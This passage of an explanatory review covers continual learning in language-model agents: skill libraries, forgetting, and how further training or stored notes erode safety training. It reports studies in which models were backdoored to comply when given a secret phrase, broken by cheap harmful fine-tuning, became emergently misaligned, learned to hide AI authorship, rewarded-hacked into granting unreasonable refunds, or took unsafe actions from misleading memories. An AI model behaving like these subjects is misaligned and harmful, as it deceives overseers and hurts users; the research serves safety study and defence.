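The library made little difference at first, when it held few skills, but helped more on later tasks and in the new world. According to the paper's abstract, Voyager reached some milestones up to 15.3 times faster than earlier methods. That figure comes from making a wooden tool, which took Voyager 6 rounds and an agent called AutoGPT 92. Voyager without the library took only 7, so stored skills contributed almost nothing to this advantage. The library did help AutoGPT, which failed all 12 attempts in the new world without Voyager's skills and succeeded in four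 with them.

Other parts of the system mattered at least as much. Choosing tasks at random reduced the number of items discovered by 93%, and removing the check on completed tasks reduced it by 73%. But the check sometimes failed to recognise spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider.

Wang, Xie and colleagues say the library reduces catastrophic forgetting. Their new-world test shows that stored programs remain usable, but they did not measure whether the agent could still find and perform each early skill after adding many later ones. The programs relied on ready-made commands for movement and crafting, so Voyager did not have to learn physical control.

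### Skill files for coding agents

Anthropic introduced a standard format for stored skills in October 2025. Each skill is a folder containing a document called SKILL.md, which gives instructions for a type of task. The folder may also contain scripts, templates or examples. The agent first sees a short description of the skill and opens the full document if it seems relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, including some duplicates, compared with 37,000 in January 2026.

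One study tested whether files of stored skills help agents on 87 tasks, such as detecting network intrusions and analysing company filings. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with skills written by people and three times without. The skills could explain how to solve a class of problems but could not contain the answer to the task. Automatic tests marked the results.

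The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smaller in software engineering and mathematics, at 11.6 and 9.7. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that pretraining already gives models more knowledge of those last two fields.

These figures probably overstate the benefit on an ordinary task, because the researchers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the two conditions. They also did not compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the gain may have come from having more text in the context.

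Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some prescribed an unnecessarily elaborate method, or replaced a better one the agent would have used without the skill. Longer skills were also usually less useful. Compact and standard-length skills raised the success rate by 19.0 and 21.5 points, but the most comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7.

### Can agents write useful skills themselves?

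The main SkillsBench result shows that a frozen model can use stored knowledge, but people had supplied that knowledge. When three of the agents wrote their own skills before solving each task, their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some agents never opened the files they had written, and others followed instructions that were stated confidently but wrong. Writing the files also took effort away from the task.

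This tested skills written in advance, whereas Voyager saved a program only after trying it and checking the result. *Skill∞* (2026) found on the same benchmark that automatic revision can make a large difference. Its agent succeeded 45.5% of the time without skills and 42.9% with skills it had generated itself. Repeatedly optimising a generic starting skill raised the success rate to 60.7%, above the 56.4% for skills written by people.

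*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) presents HExA, a system that learns by running experiments. One model, the actor, attempts physics puzzles in a simulator. Another, the evolver, compares the actor's successes and failures and updates a bank of skills and common mistakes. A retriever gives the actor the most relevant entries for the next round. In a puzzle about hitting a target with a catapult, HExA learned that the height of the drop mainly controls the range. The stored advice is to start low and repeatedly halve the interval of heights under consideration.

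After this learning phase, the researchers froze the bank and tested it on new versions of the puzzles. On the two hardest levels, models without HExA almost never succeeded. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 83% and 96%, and GPT-6 Astra solved 100% and 76%. In a separate test, skills learned only on easier puzzles raised success on the catapult from 11% to 44%. This is better evidence of transfer because the agent had not practised the catapult. But the researchers designed the puzzles themselves to require experimentation, so gains are likely to be smaller on tasks that a model can solve from general knowledge.

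Gains on everyday web tasks were more modest. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of advice from earlier attempts, on linked tasks in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. The playbook raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step tasks. It also helped on longer tasks, but success was close to zero by ten steps.

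### Is a stored skill an option?

A stored skill resembles an option, which is a skill formally defined by a start set, an internal policy and a stopping rule. The table compares an option with a Voyager program and a HExA entry.

| | Option | Voyager program | HExA entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | In any state in its start set | When its description matches the current plan and situation | When its written "when to apply" condition holds |
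| What it does | Chooses each action | Runs code | Gives a principle, sometimes with an example |
| When it ends | According to a probability for each state | When the code finishes or fails | Whenever the model moves on |

A skill file without a start set or a stopping rule can cause trouble. Li, Liu and colleagues traced the harm from some SkillsBench files to a common fault. The files prescribed one method without limiting when to use it or offering a simpler fallback. The researchers propose that every skill should state where it applies, how much work it is likely to need and what to do instead if that is too much. This would give each file something closer to a start set and a stopping rule.

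But a text skill has no fixed policy, because the model interprets it afresh each time. Its effect depends on the model, the harness and whatever else is in the context. In *SkillsBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar success rates in two harnesses without skills (36.0% and 33.8%). With the same skills, it reached 60.8% in the first and 52.8% in the second. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern.

The value of a text skill can change when the developer updates the model, even if the task and the file stay the same. This breaks the assumption behind the mathematics of options that the results depend only on the option and its starting state. A skill stored as code is closer to a true option because it runs the same way each time, although a language model still decides when to use it.

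### Forgetting without overwriting

Adding a file to a library leaves the others intact, but only because the entries are separate. Some systems instead revise a single prompt or playbook as they learn. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared such systems with weight training on Qwen3-8B. The model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt, improved financial accuracy by almost 40% during the financial stage, but after the biology stage that accuracy had fallen almost to where it started. ACE, which revises a playbook, also lost much of its gain. Something very like catastrophic forgetting can therefore occur even when what the agent learns is stored as text.

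A stored skill helps only if the agent can find it. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with the right skill and 40% without it. If it finds the skill in 95% of attempts, it succeeds 87.5% of the time. If a larger library makes searching harder and it finds the skill in only half of attempts, that falls to 65%. On a test of old tasks, this drop would count as forgetting even though the stored skill has not changed.

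*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) measured the problem by making SkillsBench progressively more realistic. The researchers first gave the agent the right skills and told it to load them. Then they let it decide what to load, added irrelevant skills, and finally made it search a collection of 34,000. Performance fell substantially even while the right skills were still directly available. Kimi, one of the models tested, loaded skills 86% of the time without being told to, but did not perform better as a result.

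Li, Liu and colleagues had found that discovering skills was usually not the main difficulty. The two findings are compatible, because each task in *SkillsBench* came with its own small folder of relevant skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) separates the two sources of failure by running each task with no skill, with skills chosen by a person, and with a full library the agent must search. The gain from no skill to chosen skills measures how much the skills help, and any drop when the agent has to search the library instead is the loss due to search.

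Retrieving several other entries along with the right one can also cause problems. In *SkillsBench*, skills raised scores by 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills, but by only 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. Conflicting advice is one plausible cause, but the tasks themselves also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of skills. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes a similar effect within a single prompt, where examples of one task can interfere with another even though no weights change. Larger libraries can cause problems besides long contexts. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites work by Song and colleagues in which agents with larger libraries failed partly because they chose the wrong skills during a task.

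A stored skill can become outdated when a website changes its menus or a company changes its rules. Li's survey describes a benchmark in which agents used skills often but gained little from them, so frequent use does not prove that a skill is still good. Someone can also plant a harmful skill, which the agent may trust as if it came from its own experience.

### Text or weights?

Letta, a company that sells software for agents with memory, takes the strongest position in favour of text. Its *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) argues that agents should learn from experience mainly by updating their context instead of their weights. Text has practical advantages, because a person can read, correct or delete an entry without changing anything else in the model, and can often reuse it with a different model. A developer can't remove a bad lesson from the weights by deleting a single line.

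A skill that people can recognise may still do little to help an agent. In *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining*, Hao and Li (2026) grouped recorded actions on office software into candidate skills. Five of the eight groups closely matched recognisable activities, such as editing a document. Yet training a model to predict sequences of these skills raised its accuracy only from 18.5% to 20.5%, and did not help on a separate web benchmark. Always guessing the most common skill did better than the trained model. The method recorded which actions occurred in a skill but not their order, so it could not distinguish copying and then pasting from the reverse. Because the experiment also trained the model's weights, it is stronger evidence about poor skills than about the limits of storing skills.

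Subramani, Arike and colleagues, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, argue that some kinds of learning probably require weight changes. They say language models handle large amounts of interrelated new material poorly in context, which limits how many new insights the models can build on one another. For example, they expect that training Talkie, a language model without modern scientific knowledge, on modern material would produce useful scientific ideas much more easily than putting that material into a very long context. This is a thought experiment, and a model that used long contexts better could weaken the argument. They also expect future agents to combine several kinds of update.

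The comparison on Qwen3-8B supports a mixed answer. Besides the sequence of three subjects, it tested the model on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its prompt-writing process received rewards only for changed facts, so nothing discouraged this loss. A version of SDFT, the self-distillation method, lost more on the unchanged facts, falling from about 0.30 to 0.15. Its teacher was the model from the previous stage, which tended to preserve old information. Reinforcement learning with GRPO learned some of the changes without a corresponding loss.

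The ranking reversed in other tests. The same version of SDFT was the only method to finish the three-subject sequence with every score at or above its starting point. It also improved at predicting share prices from company reports in later years, where the signal was weak and noisy, while GRPO and both prompt methods got worse. Weight training therefore seems better suited to broad patterns that build up slowly, and text to specific changes that an agent has to learn quickly. These experiments used one fairly small model with its reasoning mode switched off, so the results may differ for stronger models.

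Learning facts through weights also takes more preparation than saving a note. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another. The models were better at using a new fact to answer unfamiliar questions when they trained on varied examples than when they trained on the same wording repeatedly. A developer would therefore have to produce several versions of each fact, whereas a memory file needs only one.

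The two approaches can work together. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* describes tests of whether a model that identifies its current task from the context can make more targeted weight changes, and so forget less. In *RLHarness*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) alternate between rewriting an agent's skills and training its weights. They argue that fixed skills become outdated because training changes which mistakes the model makes.

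One task is to plan a route on a metro map. After the first round of training, the model sometimes skipped a station, so the system added a rule to check for missing stops. It also rewrote the examples and the instructions for choosing skills to match the new rule. With the same amount of further training, the model did better with the rewritten guidance than with the original on all four tasks tested. Replacing the guidance without further training did not always help, because the model still had to learn to use it.

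## Does further training wear away safety training?

Further training can weaken safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, but later training changes the same weights. In one 2025 experiment, a language model answered 66% of harmful requests after further training on school mathematics. Replaying 250 safety examples during that training cut the figure to 0.5%. Protection is less reliable over several rounds of training, and methods designed to prevent forgetting may not stop a model from learning bad behaviour from new data.

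### Why refusals are easy to lose

In the two-weight model, refusing a harmful request is task A and a customer's task is task B. A customer that trains a model on its own documents can therefore damage the model's refusals, even if the documents have nothing to do with harmful requests.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several reasons researchers have proposed for why refusals may be especially fragile. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If a model refuses mainly because it has learned to open with an apology, training on thousands of answers that go straight to the solution could change the opening, and the rest of the answer would change with it. Another is "elasticity", a tendency to drift back towards the behaviour learned in pretraining, which used far more data than safety training. The content of the new data also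 matters, including how closely it resembles the safety training data.

### The first evidence

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed early on that further training can weaken safety training, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

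After one pass of training on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Training on Dolly, a similar collection, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Deliberate attacks did far more harm. Training on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo follow nearly any harmful instruction.

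Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety. The model may forget its safety training, or learning to follow instructions from Alpaca may conflict with refusing harmful requests. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 gave 22.1%, still above the rate before fine-tuning.

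The problem has persisted in newer models and in other media. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that take spoken input. Training on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of attempts to get around their safeguards from below 10% to as much as 87%.

### Protecting safety in a fine-tuning service

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated the loss of refusals as ordinary catastrophic forgetting, with safety as the first task and the customer's data as the second. They assumed that a company gives a model safety training, then trains it further on data that customers upload. The company controls the training method but not the data.

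The researchers gave Llama 2 safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sounded harmful. They then trained the model on mathematics problems, film reviews or Python code. In the "poisoned" version, a tenth of this later training data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model answered afterwards, averaged over three test sets.

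| Method | Maths: clean | Maths: poisoned | Reviews: clean | Reviews: poisoned | Code: clean | Code: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0 | 76.7 | 6.2 | 78.3 | 46.4 | 86.9 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | 1.6 | 15.0 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | | 0.2 | | 0.0 | |
| EWC | 44.8 | | 1.6 | | 8.7 | |
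| MagMax | 16.0 | | 2.2 | | 9.3 | |
| Lisa | | 1.8 | | 6.6 | | 1.2 |
| SafeInstr | | 5.8 | | 6.4 | | 7.2 |
| SafeLoRA | | 24.4 | | 72.4 | | 35.5 |

Refresh Learning combines replay with brief, deliberate unlearning, and MagMax merges the models from the two stages. Lisa, SafeInstr and SafeLoRA were designed specifically for safety. Lisa alternates between training on safety data and customer data, SafeInstr mixes the two, and SafeLoRA adjusts the adapter after training.

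Dark Experience Replay (DER), which stores the model's old output scores along with each example, had the best balance of safety and accuracy, though it was not the safest method on every measure. It kept most of the benefit of the customer's training. With clean data, accuracy was 22.0% in mathematics, compared with 24.8% after ordinary training, and 94.4% on reviews, compared with 95.4%. Refresh Learning was slightly safer but lost eight points on reviews. EWC protected refusals poorly in mathematics and cut the score on code from 20.7% to 8.5%.

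A-GEM, a more efficient version of GEM, did about as well as DER on clean data but much worse on poisoned data, where the harmful examples directly contradict the stored refusals. Even with 30% of the mathematics data poisoned, DER answered only 4.8% of harmful requests. LwF failed much sooner, answering 55.6% of harmful requests when 20% of the data was poisoned. LwF's figures for clean data and 10% poisoned data are identical on all three tasks, which is surprising enough to need checking.

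DER also worked on two other models, which the researchers tested only on mathematics. It reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B. Lisa reduced the share further on Gemma-2B, to 0.6%, but its mathematics accuracy was 21.0%, compared with 32.6% for DER.

DER needed few stored examples. Its buffer was 5% of the size of the customer's dataset, or 250 examples for mathematics. With only 50 examples, its figure on poisoned mathematics data rose from 2.3% to 3.5%. This is much better than the result Qi and colleagues got by adding safety data to Alpaca, likely in part because Alssum and colleagues replayed examples from the same set they had used for safety training, whereas Qi and colleagues had to use someone else's. A developer that runs its own service can replay its own safety data, but a customer who downloads a finished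 model usually cannot. The DER experiments covered only one round of further training.

### Erosion over several domains

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) adapted a safety-trained version of Llama 2 to medicine, then law, then writing code, and measured its safety after each step. Their safety score, out of 100, is the average of the model's refusal rate on harmful requests, its truthfulness and its freedom from social bias. An extended test added finance and science.

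| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The losses accumulated, so a model that passed a safety test after its first adaptation could fail after its third. The order of the first three domains made little difference. With EWC, the result after those three was 52.1, only slightly better than with ordinary training. The researchers did not test DER over several rounds, so it is unclear whether its success over one round would last.

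SafeAnchor works mainly by gradient projection. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in which changing the adapter's weights would most affect the model's answers. Like EWC it relies on Fisher information, but it considers combinations of weights instead of each weight separately. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the variation. When the model trains on a new domain, SafeAnchor removes the part of each gradient that lies along those directions:

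g′ = g − Σⱼ (g · uⱼ) uⱼ

where g is the new task's gradient and the uⱼ are the protected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others.

GEM makes the same kind of correction only when the gradients conflict, while projection removes the part of the gradient along the protected direction at every step, even if that part would have helped the old task. In the two-weight model, where the protected direction is (1, 1)/√2, projection also corrects the first step, which GEM left unchanged. Training with projection therefore reaches (0, 2), which solves both tasks exactly, instead of GEM's (0, 1.9).

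Strict projection alone raised the safety score after training on three domains from 43.6 to 79.6, but reduced performance in the new domains from 62.7 to 58.3. SafeAnchor therefore relaxes the projection in layers where safety depends less on the weights. It also penalises changes to the model's outputs on safety examples, and retrains briefly on those examples if the refusal rate falls by more than 5%. With these measures, safety reached 85.2 and domain performance 61.4.

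### Protecting abilities from safety training

Safety training can also cause forgetting, an effect known as the alignment tax. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same projection to protect general abilities during safety training. In this case, g is the gradient from safety training, and the protected directions come from examples of general abilities, such as giving truthful answers. Their method, OGPSA, recalculates these directions every few steps because they shift during training. About 100 to 200 examples per ability were enough.

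On Qwen2.5-7B, two stages of ordinary safety training lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 64.3 to 51.9. With projection, the IFEval score was 64.0, and the score for rejecting harmful requests was also slightly higher, at 97.1 compared with 95.5. On Llama 3.1, however, projection lowered the rejection score from 99.9 to 94.5, so preserving other abilities weakened safety.

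The paper's headline result for Qwen2.5, a rise in average gain from 34.0% to 42.7%, is less impressive than it looks because most of the rise comes from one of the ten tests. The average combines percentage changes. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, projection raised the score from 0.5% to 3.0%, close to the original model's 3.3%. Because the starting figure is so small, SimpleQA supplies about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement.

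### Choosing safer training examples

Replay and SafeAnchor both need safety examples, which a customer may not have. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, instead tried to leave out the harmless examples that most weaken safety training. They suspected that these were the examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most.

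To test this, they trained models on three selections of 3,000 examples from Dolly. Qwen2.5-7B originally answered 2.1% of harmful requests. That rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after a random selection, and 5.8% after examples with gradients close to the median. The largest gradients typically came from questions with very short answers that the model would have answered at length. Training on them also left the model closer to its pretrained version than the other selections did, as elasticity predicts.

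Examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety best, but the models learned slightly less from them. The final method therefore computes gradients during training and keeps the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. The researchers tested it on four datasets in sequence: general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered, averaged over the four stages.

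| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Selection by gradient | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Random selection also helped, so some of the benefit may come from training on less data. The results varied widely between stages, and Llama 3.1 still answered nearly a fifth of harmful requests on average. The method increases computation by 51%. EWC again gave uneven protection. On a second set of attacks, Llama 3.1 answered 31.0% of requests after training with EWC, compared with 27.8% after ordinary training.

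These experiments also raise a question about SafeAnchor's starting average of 91.4, which requires a truthfulness score of at least 74 even with perfect refusal and bias scores. Bach and colleagues' newer models scored no more than about 50 on the same truthfulness test. The two studies may have scored the test differently. SafeAnchor's refusal results would be easier to interpret separately from the average.

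### What refusal tests can miss

A model can pass a refusal test by refusing too much. Alssum and colleagues trained a model on poisoned data with DER, and it then rejected 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary training. With LwF, the model rejected no more than 3%.

A model can also behave safely on the test and unsafely elsewhere. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the usual test and 63.3% when the phrase was added. Even without deliberate deception, a test of written answers provides little evidence about how an agent will use tools over a long task.

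It is also uncertain whether these results hold for larger models, because the experiments on preserving refusals used models with at most 8 billion weights. Guo, Wu and Yiu point to evidence that elasticity gets stronger in larger models, which would make safety harder to preserve. Results from the large robot policies discussed earlier suggest the opposite, since those policies needed less replay than small ones, but they were learning movements rather than refusals. The refusal experiments also trained models on at most five domains in sequence, far fewer than a model might meet in years of regular updates.

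### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a different problem, emergent misalignment. They trained language models to write code with security flaws, and the models also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

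A control experiment suggests that this was not ordinary forgetting. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, even though the models still learned to write the code. If learning to write it had overwritten safe behaviour, the context should have made little difference. The model seems to have learned something wider from the original examples, perhaps about the kind of author who would hand over unsafe code without a warning.

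A model that has lost its refusals helps a user who asks for something harmful, while an emergently misaligned model may give harmful advice to a user who asked an innocent question. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures refusals separately from other kinds of misbehaviour. Replaying examples of refusals in further training might preserve refusals without preventing emergent misalignment.

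The two main explanations for why the change spreads are that the model treats the training data as evidence about the character it should play, and that weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect unrelated behaviour too. The persona study tested both on Qwen2.5-14B by identifying a pattern of internal activity linked to misaligned characters. Removing that pattern from the model's activity throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without the harmful training produced misalignment. Removing the pattern from the weight gradients made no difference.

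That result favours the first explanation and suggests that gradient projection may protect one behaviour while another spreads by a different route. But it comes from one model, and the cause remains disputed. The rates are also uncertain, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which they changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers.

The effect also occurs in large models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The damage varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the harmful training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly.

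### Agents with safety limits

For a robot, safety may mean staying below a speed limit or keeping clear of people. Researchers express this as a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost alongside the usual reward. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost below a set limit. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) extends this to changing conditions. The agent must meet the cost limits for the current task and every earlier one, and its return on each earlier task may fall only slightly below the best it achieved there.

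In one test, a two-legged running robot lost a leg or got it back every million training steps, and incurred a cost whenever it exceeded a speed limit. In another, a robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a mug of coffee. The table shows average results over five runs. Forgetting is the drop in reward or success when the agent returns to an earlier task, scaled by how much it had learned.

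| Method | Runner: reward | Runner: forgetting | Runner: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 25,014 |

EWC alone did not keep the agent within its safety limits. It preserves whatever policy the agent has learned, including one that makes a robot run too fast. CPO, which restricts each update to limit safety violations, was much safer on the runner but forgot more than twice as much as EWC. The earlier study *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) also found more forgetting with CPO than with EWC.

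Safe EWC combines the two aims by subtracting five times the cost from the reward before applying EWC. This worked well on the runner, but the arm succeeded in only 14% of its attempts. The arm's low cost is weak evidence of safety, because an arm that hardly moved would also avoid spilling coffee.

Safety and memory do not always conflict. On a four-legged robot with a similar speed limit, PPO-Lag, which adjusts the penalty for violations as it learns, forgot almost nothing and violated the limit about a ninth as much as PPO. On the arm, however, it succeeded only 12% of the time.

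The researchers told the agent when each task changed. All these limits were also soft, meaning that the agent could break them occasionally if its average cost stayed low enough. A robot working near people may need limits that it never breaks, even while it adapts, because a brief lapse during the stability gap could injure someone.

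## How could an agent's goals change after deployment?

An agent could acquire new goals after release by learning from work that rewards the wrong things, by rethinking the values it started with, or by picking up goals from other copies of itself. Subramani and colleagues describe these pathways in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026). The case for them is theoretical and mostly concerns agents that learn better than today's. In experiments, agents that store notes from harmless tasks, or train on exercises they set themselves, often become more likely to carry out harmful requests, but this need not mean that their goals have changed.

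### Learning on the job

Before release, a developer chooses a model's training tasks and can remove those that reward bad behaviour and add examples of the behaviour it wants. An agent that kept learning after release would get much of its training from the work its users gave it, and that training would reinforce whatever behaviour succeeded at that work. Chan raises a related concern, that many techniques for making models behave as intended assume a single model that stays the same.

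Some jobs reward bad behaviour, and an agent could learn it from them. Subramani and colleagues compare such agents to staff who bill by the hour, who can become less honest about their time, and to negotiators, who can become more manipulative. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026), in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. What an agent learns from one such job might spread to unrelated behaviour, as in emergent misalignment.

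A commenter on the post added "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The researchers replied that wireheading can happen without learning after release, but that such learning makes it more likely.

The argument holds only if bad incentives are common enough, and the updates large enough, to outweigh the earlier training. Subramani and colleagues accept that many jobs may have no such incentives. They also suggest that developers could give an agent a little "character training" each day before it returns to work. Character training strengthens the traits and values the developer wants a model to have.

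### What agents learn from harmless tasks

Agents can become less safe even when all their work is harmless and their weights never change. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models build up notes from ordinary tasks on websites and in a simulated home. They then gave the agents harmful tasks and added the three most relevant notes to each prompt.

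In one version, the notes stayed fixed after the learning phase, and all seven models carried out a larger share of the harmful tasks on all three benchmarks, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. In the other version, the agents kept adding notes as they worked, and the table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that five models carried out. As a control, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length.

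| Model | Web: no notes | Web: notes | Web: extra instructions | Home: no notes | Home: notes | Home: extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

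The extra instructions had little effect, so the content of the notes must explain most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues argue that notes from harmless work make the agent more inclined to act because they describe how to finish a task but not when to refuse one. Adding more notes to each prompt made GPT-4o less safe, although each note was harmless by itself. The models did not recover on their own in runs of about 800 steps.

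Part of the rise reflects greater skill rather than less caution. In the simulated home, between 18% and 39% of the cases where notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one, depending on the model, arose mainly because the notes helped the agent format its output correctly. The agent could then complete a harmful task that it would otherwise have failed.

In a further test, the researchers mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agent's experience. When GPT-4o stored its refusals of these tasks, harmful behaviour rose much less, even if it also stored examples of carrying some of them out. However, it completed fewer harmless tasks. When it stored only examples of carrying out the harmful tasks, it became steadily less safe.

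### Agents that rewrite their memory, tools and weights

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of changes. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's own updates lead to unintended harm.

In one memory test, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems for three rounds and summarised its strategies. With these summaries in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the model to treat the summaries as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

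Another memory test comes closest to the first pathway. A simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of conversation, with ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds, then suddenly became much worse by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings, which nobody had intended to teach it. The detailed record covers only one model and one type of job.

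Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases, across sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which an agent's memories of past ratings favoured a bad action. In one, a user had been shot, and the medical agent only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Seven leading models chose the bad action in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so this figure measures how readily models follow such patterns and doesn't estimate how often ordinary work produces them.

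Changes to weights had a more gradual effect. In Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains itself on them. The researchers tested two 7-billion-weight models every ten steps for 200 steps, and their safety declined steadily. Later safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Some of these models started as base versions without a developer's usual safety training, so they may have had weaker safeguards to lose. A separate computer-use agent avoided phishing sites before it trained itself but clicked on them afterwards.

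The tool experiments are weaker evidence about goals. In each of 25 tests, an agent was given a harmless task, for which it might write a tool, and then a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely on 65.5% of the second tasks. For example, an agent had a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, and reused it on medical records, where ages and postcodes could still identify patients. Agents were also poor at checking other people's code. The best model rejected 7.3% of 371 samples of popular software with malicious code hidden inside, and 69.0% when instructed to assess safety first. These agents were careless or missed the danger, but nothing suggests that they were pursuing a new aim.

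A system can become less safe without any change to the model or its memory. Shao and colleagues used a program to redesign the steps an agent followed, rewarding only success at programming. After 20 rounds, harmful coding requests succeeded 83.1% of the time, up from 54.4%. The final design produced three answers and combined them in a step that tended to favour the most detailed one, which was sometimes also the most harmful.

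### Rethinking its own values

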